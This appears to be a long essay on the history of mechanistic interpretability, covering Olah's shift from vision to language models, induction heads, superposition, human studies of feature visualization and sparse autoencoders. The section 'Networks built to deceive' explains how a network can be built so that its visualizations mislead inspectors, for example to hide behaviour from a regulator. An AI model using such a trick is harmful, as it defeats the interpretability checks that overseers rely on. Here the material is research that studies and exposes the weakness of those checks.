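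The first long account of the new work was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (December 2021). Of its 25 authors, only Olah, who led the project, had also co-written *Zoom In*. Cammarata, Goh and Chelsea Voss, who had all worked on the circuits thread, appear only among the many people thanked for support and comments. So the OpenAI group did not move to Anthropic together, and Olah started again with mostly new colleagues.

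Shan Carter, who also co-wrote *Zoom In*, had joined him by April 2024, when they and three others signed a hiring notice. In the notice, Anthropic (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Its own team had 17 of them, after hiring ten people in 2023. In a field that small, one team's choice of subject could change what a large share of the researchers worked on.

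Cammarata and Goh stayed at OpenAI longer and also took up language models. In May 2023 they and several colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. OpenAI put the explanations online in a viewer with a page for each neuron. In June 2024 a team that included Goh added a viewer for features that sparse autoencoders had found in GPT-2 and GPT-4. Both viewers resembled Microscope but showed excerpts of text instead of photographs and generated pictures. So OpenAI was still building public catalogues of this kind three and four years after it launched Microscope.

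### Olah's reasons

Olah's aim had never been specific to images. On his website, he describes his work as turning neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, without mentioning any particular kind of network. Dario Amodei recalls that the two of them chose language when they left OpenAI, which suggests that the change was part of the plan for the new company.

Olah's main argument to Wiblin for that plan was that companies would keep building larger models whatever safety researchers did, and that large models differed in kind from small ones. For example, some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions that they could demonstrably answer correctly. He thought "bullshit" might be a more accurate word for this than "lying". The problem does not appear in a small model that can barely write a coherent sentence, so researchers could not study it there.

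Researchers need access to the largest models if the most useful safety research depends on them. Olah estimated that people working on other organisations' models were one to three years behind. Even inside a company that trained large models, a safety team not closely involved in the training might lag by six months to a year. Such models cost a lot to run, need special software, and are often understood only by the people who train them. Olah wanted Anthropic to train large models itself so that safety research could keep up.

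Wiblin raised the objection that this might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Olah had a lot of sympathy for it, and worried in particular about races in which companies cut corners on safety. But he thought access to large models made safety research much more effective. He compared a laboratory that puts 5% of its effort into safety with one that puts in 50%. If safety work on the largest models is twenty times as effective, that matters more than the tenfold difference in effort. He made up these figures for illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. He also argued that if large models turned out to be too dangerous to build, only people who worked with them could produce evidence strong enough to win support for a moratorium.

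This reasoning supports studying the newest models, but not necessarily language models. Olah's own example of safety research that had needed a state-of-the-art model was the study of neurons in CLIP's image network. The same reasoning would have justified studying each new vision model as it came out, but hardly several more years on InceptionV1, which was already seven years old.

Olah was also interested in how networks change as they grow. Researchers had found that a language model's average error falls smoothly with its size, following a formula called a scaling law:

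error = a · N⁻ᵏ

Here N is the number of weights, and a and k are constants measured by experiment. If k were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have about 79% of the error. Particular skills do not improve as smoothly. A model may be unable to do some kind of arithmetic until it reaches a certain size, and then suddenly manage it. Anthropic's researchers suspected that a circuit inside the model changes abruptly at that size, and they wanted to find that circuit. They needed models of different sizes to do this, whereas the circuits thread had concentrated on one finished network.

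Language models also offered an opening, because Olah did not think anyone had yet explained their mechanisms by starting from the network's parts and working upwards, as he preferred to do. Many researchers already studied the insides of language models, especially Google's BERT, but he described most of this work as top-down. They would start with a property such as a part of speech and test whether they could detect it somewhere in the network. In their first attempts, Olah and his colleagues had worked out a couple of simple circuits, and he said that doing so "seems quite easy". He also called himself an amateur in the area and thought scepticism was reasonable until someone had shown that the approach worked.

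None of these reasons involves broken software, and Olah still thought there was more to find in vision models. He told Wiblin that anyone who looked carefully inside a neural network would probably find something nobody had seen before. But he thought some directions might have a higher impact than others, and gave language models as one example. He still described Distill as the place where he mostly published, and it had not yet announced its hiatus when he left OpenAI.

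### What carried over from vision

The introduction to *A Mathematical Framework* notes that no project comparable to the circuits thread existed for language models. Elhage and colleagues called their series the Transformer Circuits Thread. They kept the original thread's goal of recovering an algorithm from the weights, and its practice of publishing on the web with interactive diagrams and comments from other researchers. But they wrote that the approach had to be "significantly rethought".

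They began with much simpler networks. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, has 96 layers. The networks in the paper have at most two, and no ordinary neurons at all. They consist mainly of attention heads, which in a language model move information from one word to another. (Language models actually process tokens, which can be words or parts of words.)

In a convolutional network, a weight has a fixed place. A curve detector in InceptionV1 always looks for a piece of the curve at, say, two squares up and one to the left, which is why Olah's group could see the shape of the curve in a grid of weights. An attention head has no such grid. It chooses where to look by comparing the words themselves:

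score(i, j) = Σ M[a, b] · xᵢ[a] · xⱼ[b], summed over all a and b

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent the words at positions i and j, and M is a table of weights. Softmax turns the scores into shares, A(i, j), that add up to 1. The head then copies information in those proportions:

output at i = Σ A(i, j) · V xⱼ, summed over all positions j

V is a second table of weights, which determines what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues found that they could study it separately from M, which determines where the head attends. M is harder to interpret than a weight in InceptionV1, because each of its entries multiplies two activations instead of one. Convolution is a special case of attention. A head that always attends at a fixed offset, such as one position back, acts like one cell of a convolutional grid, and the paper shows that any convolution can be written as a sum of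 such heads.

The second big difference is the transformer's running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. In InceptionV1, the ReLU step treats every neuron separately, which somewhat favors storing one feature per neuron. Nothing similar happens to the individual numbers in the stream. Suppose the stream holds just two numbers, (3, 1), and a later part reads them with the weights (2, 1). That part computes 2·3 + 1·1 = 7. If both lists are rotated by 90 degrees, the stream becomes (−1, 3) and the weights become (−1, 2), and the result is still 1 + 6 = 7. The network behaves identically if every part that uses the stream is rotated in the same way, so there is no reason to expect the first number in the stream to mean anything by itself. A Microscope-style page for each number would therefore be of little use.

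However, the stream makes some things easier. Layers only add to it, so researchers can multiply the weights one layer uses to write to the stream by the weights a later layer uses to read from it. The product is the effective connection between the two layers, even if many others lie between them. Olah's group had done something like this in InceptionV1, but had to ignore a ReLU between the layers. In a transformer's stream the multiplication is almost exact, because it ignores only a step that rescales the numbers.

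With these methods the researchers found a circuit they called an induction head, which helps a model to repeat a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Suppose a model has read "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" and has to predict the next word:

1. A head in the first layer looks one position back from every word and records what it finds. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that the word before it was "Mrs".
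2. A head in the second layer starts from the final "Mrs" and looks for a position that follows an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The same head copies "Dursley" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it.

Olah discovered induction heads, and they were probably among the simple circuits he had mentioned to Wiblin. To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave a model random tokens, repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, even though knowing which words usually follow which could not have helped. The random tokens served much the same purpose as the drawn curves in the study of InceptionV1, since both removed everything except the pattern that the circuit was supposed to detect.

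The older approach should have worked best on the ordinary neurons of larger language models. These neurons have an activation step that resembles ReLU, and their layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues planned to study them as researchers had studied InceptionV1's neurons in the circuits thread, but they could rarely form a convincing idea of what a neuron responded to. The main exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In their paper, they called this failure a major weakness and suspected that it was caused by superposition, which had already troubled the work on vision.

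### New tools for new models

Lucid would have been little help with any of this, even if its developers had kept it up to date. It depends on changing pixels in small steps, and words cannot change that way because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Researchers can get around this, but not with Lucid as it stands. The largest language models were also too large for the usual research software. Olah told Wiblin that people probably underestimated how much special engineering any kind of safety research on these models required.

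Nelson Elhage, with help from three colleagues, therefore built Garcon, a library for reading the activations and weights of a model of any size. Olah wrote PySvelte, which makes it easier to use interactive diagrams from Python, the programming language most AI researchers use. Elhage and Catherine Olsson built an internal website on top of Garcon that showed examples from the training text and let users edit a passage and watch the activations and attention patterns change. *A Mathematical Framework* describes this site as very important to how the team's ideas developed.

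Olah's new team at Anthropic soon had something like a Microscope for language models, but only its own staff could use it. Anthropic released PySvelte and published an article about Garcon. The team's tool was less open than Microscope partly because of the models involved. Anyone could download InceptionV1, so OpenAI lost nothing by publishing pictures of its neurons. When Wiblin asked what researchers without large budgets could still do, Olah suggested that a few organisations might train models and many people might study them, but he added that it was unclear how to share such models responsibly and safely.

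By 2024 researchers were bringing some of the methods back to vision. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, the post that announced the Prisma toolkit, Joseph and Nanda explained that many techniques for language models also work on vision transformers, because the architectures are so similar. But in a typical language model a word can only take information from earlier words, while the patches of an image can all take information from one another. This makes it less clear which way information is flowing, or what an induction head would be. Language models also have a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 tokens, that researchers can use to label what they find, and images have no equivalent. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

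### The argument over priorities

Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah on *A Mathematical Framework* and later ran Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explained why he favoured language in his January 2023 list of open problems. He wanted to understand an AI system of roughly human ability well enough to help align it, meaning to make it act as people intend, and he thought language models were far more likely than image models to be a core part of such a system. He said most of the field had moved to language for the same reason.

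He held this view tentatively. He expected the most powerful systems to handle images as well as text, and he called guessing which kind of model would matter hard and "very suspect". He wanted the field to pursue varied research and encouraged people drawn to image circuits to study them. The results on InceptionV1 were among the main things that had persuaded him that reverse engineering a neural network was possible. He was most interested in using image models to answer general questions, such as how much researchers would have to redo if the field adopted a new architecture.

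A year later, Nanda helped Joseph with the Prisma announcement, which called it "crucial" to build up mechanistic interpretability outside language. One LessWrong reader objected to that word. The reader agreed that studying several kinds of model was a reasonable way to spread bets, but thought mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful for any kind of model. The reader compared this to fusion power, which many countries will eventually need, though studying how to build plants in many countries is not urgent while nobody has a working one. The reader also saw no reason to expect a method good enough for language to fail on images.

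Some replies defended the field's record. One commenter argued that interpretability aims to explain how models work, and gave the example of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it has just read. Induction heads were supposed to explain this ability, but the first reader doubted that they did. Another commenter gave them a larger role but was still "fairly confused" about the subject. The first reader thought a method should do some specific thing better than existing ones, at least in a test.

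The fusion comparison counts against the word "crucial", but it does not show that researchers should begin with language. If nobody has a working fusion plant, it makes sense to build the first one wherever that is easiest, and another commenter thought the easiest place to start in this research might be image models. They are much smaller than language models that do comparably impressive things, so there is less to explain. The commenter linked to *The surprising parameter efficiency of vision models*, a post on the same forum, and gave the example of Stable Diffusion, a capable image generator that is tiny by the standards of language models.

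For some image models, researchers also know exactly what the right output is. An image autoencoder compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, so a perfect one would return the original. For a network that stores a three-dimensional scene, a researcher can design the scene and check the network's output at every point. With language models, nobody knows the ideal probability of each possible next word in a sentence. A researcher can see that a circuit makes a sensible word more likely, but not whether it raises the probability by the right amount.

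The same commenter suspected that language makes researchers overconfident. Grammar and ordinary speech supply ready-made concepts, so researchers look for the circuit that identifies, say, an indirect object, and are unlikely to look for one that detects something useful but unnamed. Images contain a lot of structure without familiar names, and studying them would force researchers to learn how to deal with it. High-low frequency detectors, which Olah's group had not expected to find, are one such feature from the earlier work.

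However, the commenter was thinking mainly of models that generate or reconstruct images. A classifier such as InceptionV1 learns from labels that people chose, so many of its features, like floppy ears, have familiar names. The commenter's argument about known outputs doesn't apply to it either, because an image has no obviously correct probability for each of the 1,000 labels. So even this case for studying images gives little reason to finish the circuits thread's map of InceptionV1.

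Other safety researchers have disagreed about image generators for a different reason. Some point out that people ultimately care about the physical world. Researchers who find a pattern linking the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model still don't know how it relates to actual humans and dogs, while an image generator has to represent what they look like and where they tend to be. Others reply that interpretability researchers are still working on more basic questions, such as when networks form modules, and that the answers should be much the same for text and images. If so, researchers can choose whichever models are most convenient.

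Joseph went further than the other defenders of vision research and suggested that language might be the special case. People have already divided the world into words, she argued, so a model trained on language starts with concepts that suit human readers. A model that learns from images alone, or from some sense that people lack, may divide the world differently, and methods that worked on such a model would be more general. She compared the two cases to ordinary and abstract algebra. She called these ideas intuitions she had yet to formalise. She also mostly agreed with the reader who had objected to "crucial", and said the criticism might change how she presented the project.

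## Had the methods reached their limits?

The circuits thread might have run into trouble even if its researchers had stayed with vision models. Its methods worked best on neurons with a single meaning, and many neurons have several. Experiments with volunteers also raised doubts about the generated pictures, and researchers lacked a good way to test cause and effect in newer models. Some of these obstacles fit the dates of the decline better than others.

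### Three features in two neurons

Olah's group suspected that polysemantic neurons came from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A made-up layer with only two neurons, n₁ and n₂, shows how this could work. Suppose the layer has to represent cars, dogs and lamps:

| Image shows | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a different direction in the layer. Three ordinary neurons in the next layer can recover all three features:

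car = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

dog = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

lamp = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

A lamp gives 0, 0 and 1, and a car gives 1, 0 and 0. But if a car and a dog appear together, both neurons fire, and the next layer wrongly detects a lamp and misses the car and the dog. The arrangement works only if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image. Olah and colleagues gave the same condition for the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog neurons.

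A catalogue with one page per neuron would be misleading for this layer. The page for n₁ would show cars and lamps, and the page for n₂ would show dogs and lamps. Neither would show that the network has a working lamp feature. The weights are also hard to read. The car detector has a negative weight from n₂ only to cancel lamps, but the weight makes it look as if dogs were evidence against cars.

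Real layers have room for many more features than this. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as one in which few features are active at a time, far fewer than the layer has neurons, and the network has many more features than neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks stored more than two features only if each feature was usually absent, and the stored features interfered somewhat with one another.

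Superposition explains why Olah's group could not keep studying InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. It doesn't explain why researchers chose language models instead, where the problem was worse. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rare in large language models, whereas Olah's group believed that the typical neuron in InceptionV1 was understandable. Vision transformers are also more polysemantic than convolutional networks, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, so researchers who wanted to avoid superposition had good reason to stay with InceptionV1.

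### Testing the pictures on people

For years researchers judged feature visualization mostly by how convincing the pictures looked. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron inside InceptionV1 will do. Ten people saw pairs of photographs and had to pick the one that strongly activated a certain neuron, while the other did the opposite. For guidance, they saw pictures generated with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, real photographs with an equally extreme effect on the neuron, or nothing.

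Without guidance, people did little better than guessing. Generated pictures raised their accuracy to 82%, but photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, raised it to 92%. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident with photographs than with generated pictures. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, 72% against 91%, and experts did no better than lay people. People did not score significantly higher on neurons that the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, which weakens the suspicion that published examples were unrepresentative.

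The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a network treats real images. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking the test images from the two extremes of each neuron's activation range.

Supporters of feature visualization could still argue that its real strength was separating causes from coincidences, such as the dog from the lawn it stands on. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowdworkers. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. The square hid the area that mattered most to the neuron's activation in one copy and the area that mattered least in the other. Participants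 had to say which copy still activated the neuron more.

People got this right 60% of the time with no guidance and 67% with generated pictures. Photographs, partly blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and generated pictures all gave 66% or 67%. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was still visible would have scored about 63%. The two lead authors did only slightly better than the crowdworkers when they took the test. A fixed square is a crude way to remove a cause, since it can miss part of an eye or hide half the face along with it. Still, generated pictures should have helped most with this kind of question, and they had no measurable advantage over photographs. Mixing the two gave no clear benefit either, though Olah's group had recommended using them together.

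Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that none of the nine vision models they tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and that the latest designs scored somewhat worse. They repeated the pairs test on 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from a million images to 400 million. The researchers had reason to expect larger models to be easier to understand, because such models make more human-like decisions and, with more neurons, might need less superposition.

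The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top, with a matching change at the bottom. People's accuracy fell almost to chance when generated pictures guided them, and it also dropped sharply when photographs did. People had evidently learned what drives a neuron to its maximum but little about how it usually behaves. This supports the slow approach that Olah's group took with curve detectors, which was to sample images from the whole range of activations.

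The comparison between models has two weaknesses. Researchers had developed feature visualization mainly on InceptionV1, so the method's settings suited that network best, although Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the most important ones for each model. They also tested single neurons, so if a larger network stores its features as combinations of neurons, it could have clear features and still score badly.

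### Networks built to deceive

Robert Geirhos and four co-authors went further in *Don't trust your eyes* and built networks whose generated pictures are simply wrong. Their trick needs only a handful of extra neurons. Suppose F is InceptionV1's neuron for feathers and D is its neuron for doughnuts. A small classifier, E, outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it comes from feature visualization, and k is a very large number:

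B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, the classifier's output E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Neuron A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart, because visualizations start as noise and never come to look like photographs, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the visualizations for the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use such a circuit to hide something from a regulator who relied on the visualizations.

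Nobody had tampered with the network in the circuits thread, so the researchers also checked an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated pictures for the labels in its last layer and asked whether, say, a generated cat activates the same neurons on its way through the network as a photographed cat. They measured the correlation r between the activations in each layer and put it on a common scale:

score = (r(picture, photograph) − r(different labels)) / (r(same label) − r(different labels))

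Suppose two photographs of cats correlate at 0.5, a photographed cat and a photographed aeroplane at 0.3, and a generated cat and a photographed cat at 0.32. The score is then (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1. In roughly the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the measured scores were close to zero, so a generated cat resembled photographed cats about as little as a photographed aeroplane would. The scores rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that the generated images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

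This result covers labels at the output end of the network. It doesn't test the pictures of early-layer neurons such as the curve detectors.

The paper's mathematical argument is more general. Feature visualization searches for a function's maximum, which reveals little about the rest of the function. Suppose two neurons see a single pixel whose brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and one has activation x while the other has activation x¹⁰. Both activations are lowest for black and highest for white, so the neurons' pictures are identical. But at a brightness of 0.8, the first neuron's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.11. Geirhos and his co-authors proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a better prediction of a neuron's activation than always guessing the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. The proof rules out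 a guarantee, but it doesn't show that pictures of typical neurons mislead people. The researchers still considered feature visualization useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming what a neuron does.

### How far the criticism reaches

Olah's group had already mostly followed this advice. In the study of curve detectors, generated pictures were one of seven kinds of evidence, and the hand-written copy of the circuit did not depend on them. The experiments therefore do little to weaken the claim that InceptionV1 detects curves. They cast more doubt on claims about neurons that the group examined less thoroughly, and on any conclusion that a visitor to Microscope drew from a generated picture alone.

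Other researchers tried to improve the pictures. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) explained why Lucid's method fails on large modern networks. Lucid builds an image from waves and weakens the narrow ones, which carry fine detail. With a vision transformer, the images still had far more fine detail than photographs do.

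Their method, MACO, gives every wave a fixed strength, equal to its average strength in real photographs. The program can change only the phase of each wave, which determines where its stripes fall:

image = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), where the program adjusts φ and leaves r alone

Here r holds the strengths, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. Fel and colleagues adjusted the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. They needed only two random transformations, compared with the ten from Lucid they had used for the older method. They tested pictures made for one network by running them through other networks. For pictures made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, a second network classified 88% of MACO's pictures as the intended object, compared with 25% of the older method's.

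They also gave 174 people a version of the covered-square test on three networks. People did significantly better with MACO's pictures than with the older ones, which gave no significant improvement over having no pictures. The success was modest, because the test covered only the networks' final labels. Fel and colleagues warned that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. A network may respond to something that never occurs in photographs, and a method restricted to natural-looking images could hide it. *VITAL* (2025) describes another method, whose pictures beat MACO's in three tasks with 58 people. Feature visualization was therefore still improving years after Lucid's last release.

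The criticism is also unlikely to be why the original researchers ended the thread, because most of it came later. Borowski and colleagues published their experiment in October 2020, but the study of causes followed in June 2021, two months after the thread's last article, and the other two critical papers came out in 2023. The criticism may still have discouraged newcomers from taking up the older methods.

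### Spoiling an image without destroying it

To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers can compare an intact input with a corrupted one, as Żukowska and colleagues did with zebras. In another version of this test, researchers copy a single activation from the intact run into the corrupted one. If this restores the right answer, that activation carried information the network needed. This is stronger evidence than detecting the information in the network, because a network may hold information it never uses.

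Images are harder to corrupt cleanly than text. The abstract of William Rudman's talk *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes the lack of research on models that combine images and text to the absence of good methods for corrupting images, and *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), which presents his remedy, gives the same reason. Researchers had commonly added random noise, which disturbs everything in the image at once and makes it hard to tell which change caused the effect. The new method uses existing collections of labelled photographs to find pairs that differ in one respect. A photograph labelled "goat, lying, grass" might be paired with one of a different kind of animal lying on grass.

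Rudman also described unfinished work with edited photographs, such as a banana turned purple. Asked for the fruit's colour, a model can answer from the image or from its general knowledge that bananas are yellow. A researcher could hardly separate these two sources without a clean pair of original and edited images. Rudman had found a mechanism in the model that reliably controls which answer it gives.

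Rudman had a reason to stress the gap his method was meant to fill, but researchers already had some tools. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had presented one for causal tests on BLIP, a model that handles images and text. The problem remains, though. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured whether the image areas that matter causally to several such models are also the areas one would expect. It found almost no relationship, whether it corrupted the images by blurring them or with an image generator. For one model, LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation was 0.04 with one method and −0.02 with the other. But the measured effect of particular parts changed with the method. In November 2026, *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* still warned that the choice of corruption can change where in a model an effect seems to occur.

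Rudman claimed only that this obstacle slowed work on multimodal models, and it probably did. It is a poor explanation for the end of the circuits thread, because Olah's group tested its account of the curve circuit by setting the weights by hand, which required no corrupted images.

### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition needed a method that could find features even when no single neuron represents them. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

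x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the original activations x, each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current image, and b is a constant. The list is longer than the number of neurons, and training adjusts it, along with the rule for calculating the strengths, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

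In the layer with two neurons, a lamp produces the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could represent this exactly as one unit of "car", (1, 0), plus one unit of "dog", (0, 1), for a penalty of 2λ. If its list also contains a direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), it can represent the lamp as 1.41 units of that direction, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Because lamps are common and cars with dogs are rare, training favours a list with a separate entry for lamps. The autoencoder will still represent a car next to a dog as a lamp, because both produce the same activations.

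The idea behind sparse autoencoders came from research on vision. *Structuring Sparsity* traces it to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in 1996 trained an algorithm to describe natural images using few active parts at a time. The algorithm learned edge detectors like those in the brain's primary visual cortex. But the version that made superposition manageable in neural networks came largely from work on language models. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models, as did a group at Anthropic. The Anthropic group included Olah and Shan Carter, who had described the problem of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 three years earlier.

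### The return to InceptionV1

Within about a year, Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1, the network in which the problem had first hindered circuits research. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, she trained autoencoders on five early layers, with up to eight times as many features as neurons. She sampled activations from ten positions in each training image, favouring positions with strong activations because most of an image is background, which activates the network only weakly.

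Besides the curve detectors that filled the gaps in the original family, she found features underlying neurons that Olah's group had been unable to classify. One was neuron 44 in the layer conv2d1, which the autoencoder split into detectors for gradual changes in brightness at several angles, for colour contrast, and for complex edge patterns. A neuron for boundaries with fur on one side combined a general boundary detector with one specific to fur.

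Gorton's clearest example was neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it into one detector for each angle, plus a third feature that still responded to both. She suspected this third feature was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As the penalty rose, the feature for both angles shrank and the two single-angle features grew. The test supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

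Gorton called the paper a very early report and did not measure how often the method succeeds. In the later two of the five layers, she had trained on only one of InceptionV1's parallel branches because she expected each feature to stay within a single branch. She corrected this assumption after training an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight on the branch she had studied, and many were spread widely. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, as the thread's article on branches had reported. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* later gave examples of features spread over more than one layer. An autoencoder trained on a single whole layer would capture only part of such a feature.

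*Structuring Sparsity* raises a more basic objection. Nick Cammarata, who led the original work on curve detectors, is one of its authors. An ordinary autoencoder can only list separate directions, so it has to cut a continuous property such as a curve's angle into slices. On this account, the number of "missing" curve detectors depends partly on how finely the autoencoder slices. The paper's alternative groups directions into blocks and penalises the number of active blocks:

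loss = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

Within an active block, the directions can combine freely, so one block can represent every angle. The researchers tested this on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Their block methods recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each feature, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But they had designed the blocks for the kind of structure in that data. The result for InceptionV1's curves is better evidence because nobody had designed the network to suit the method. They also used MACO to picture points within a block from another vision model, and the images changed smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets.

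### Circuits made of features

The thread had set out to trace the connections between features as well as find them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by Jinyeong Kim, Junhyeok Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University, did both. The team trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, including CLIP. These autoencoders keep only the strongest few features for each image patch and set the rest to zero, rather than penalising the features' total strength. The team labelled 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 volunteers from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than the models' own neurons, in every layer. In one transformer's second layer, the team found curve detectors that together cover all angles.

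To build a circuit, the program starts from the features that matter most to the network's answer and works backwards. It estimates the importance of a connection from an earlier feature u to a later feature d like this:

importance = (effect of d on the answer) × (effect of u on d) × (u − typical value of u)

Suppose u is 2 units above its typical value, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the score for "Granny Smith" by 3. The connection from u to d then contributes about 3 points to the score (2 × 0.5 × 3). The program keeps the earlier features with the strongest connections to those it has already chosen, and repeats this until it reaches the first layer.

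The researchers removed everything but the circuit and measured how much of the network's score for the correct label remained, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In the standard vision transformer, circuits made of features kept 94% of the score and circuits made of neurons kept 61%. In CLIP, the figures were 82% and 32%. This is direct evidence that polysemantic neurons had been an obstacle to circuits research and that sparse autoencoders remove much of that obstacle. The researchers also used the circuits to find misleading associations in image classifiers and correct them by hand.

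The program made the circuits readable by averaging each feature over the hundreds of patches in an image, which discards where the features appear. A circuit therefore shows that wheels and windows count towards "car" but not that the windows must be above the wheels. In InceptionV1, this spatial layout was the most informative part of the weights.

The paper describes its methods as extensions of work on language models, where researchers had already replaced neurons with features and traced circuits between them. Joseph and colleagues, who released trained autoencoders with Prisma, also drew on methods from language research. The delay fits the view that the circuits thread had reached a scientific limit. Little new work on InceptionV1 appeared while researchers had no practical way to deal with superposition, and Gorton presented the new method as a chance to return to the thread's original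 project.

But the remedy did not require a language model. Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding was more than twenty years old when Olah's group described superposition, and InceptionV1 was small and free to download. Someone could have trained a sparse autoencoder on it in 2021. By then, the researchers who best understood the problem had begun to move to language models, where they helped to solve it.

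## Did missing tools hold vision research back?

Joseph and colleagues offered a more practical explanation for vision's lag. In *Prisma*, they argued that vision lacked the accessible software and trained networks that had helped drive progress on language. They had just built a toolkit, so they had an interest in saying this, but *IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to lines at different angles, also credits recent progress in mechanistic interpretability largely to tools that make it easy to inspect a transformer's internals. It lists Prisma with two other libraries as "standard infrastructure".

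If missing tools held vision research back, it must have been harder to start studying vision models than language models for reasons unrelated to the science. Vision research should also have picked up once somebody supplied the tools.

### What a toolkit saves

Most machine-learning software is meant for training networks and offers little help with taking a trained one apart, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. An image goes in, an answer comes out, and the program normally discards the activations in between. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda originally wrote for language models such as GPT-2, lets a researcher keep those activations or change them while the network runs. It uses hooks, which are small functions that the program calls at a named point in the network. In the style of TransformerLens, this hook switches off one attention head:

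```python
def switch_off_head_4(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 4] = 0
    return z

model.run_with_hooks(
    image, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.11.attn.hook_z", switch_off_head_4)]
)
```

Here z holds the outputs of every head in a layer, and the quoted text specifies the layer. If the network recognises a cat only with the head on, the head matters for recognising that cat.

Without such a library, researchers have to find the right place in each network's own code. The names differ even between similar language models. For example, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in LLaMA (Dumas, *nnterp*, 2025). This preparation is hardest on people with little time. If a student has ten weeks for a project, and would need four to get a vision transformer ready but only one for a language model, they have good reason to choose the language model.

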